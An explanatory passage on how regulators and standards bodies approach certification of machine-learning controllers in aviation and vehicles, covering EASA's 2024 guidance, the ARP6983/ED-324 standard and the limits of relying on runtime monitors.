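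In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper with guidance on machine-learning systems that assist people or work alongside them. Under this guidance, developers should define the conditions in which a system will operate, justify their choice of training data, and provide evidence that the system will perform well on new data from those conditions. The system should also monitor whether its inputs are within the defined range. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint group to write a process standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324.

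DO-178C, ISO 26262 and EASA's guidance ask for evidence that a system has stated properties, not a forecast of its individual actions. Hobbs and colleagues think runtime monitors could provide a near-term route to certification for controllers that don't fit existing standards. But they say engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself. If a controller drove towards obstacles hundreds of times a day, the vehicle's safety would depend each time on its brakes and sensors working and the monitor's assumptions being correct.
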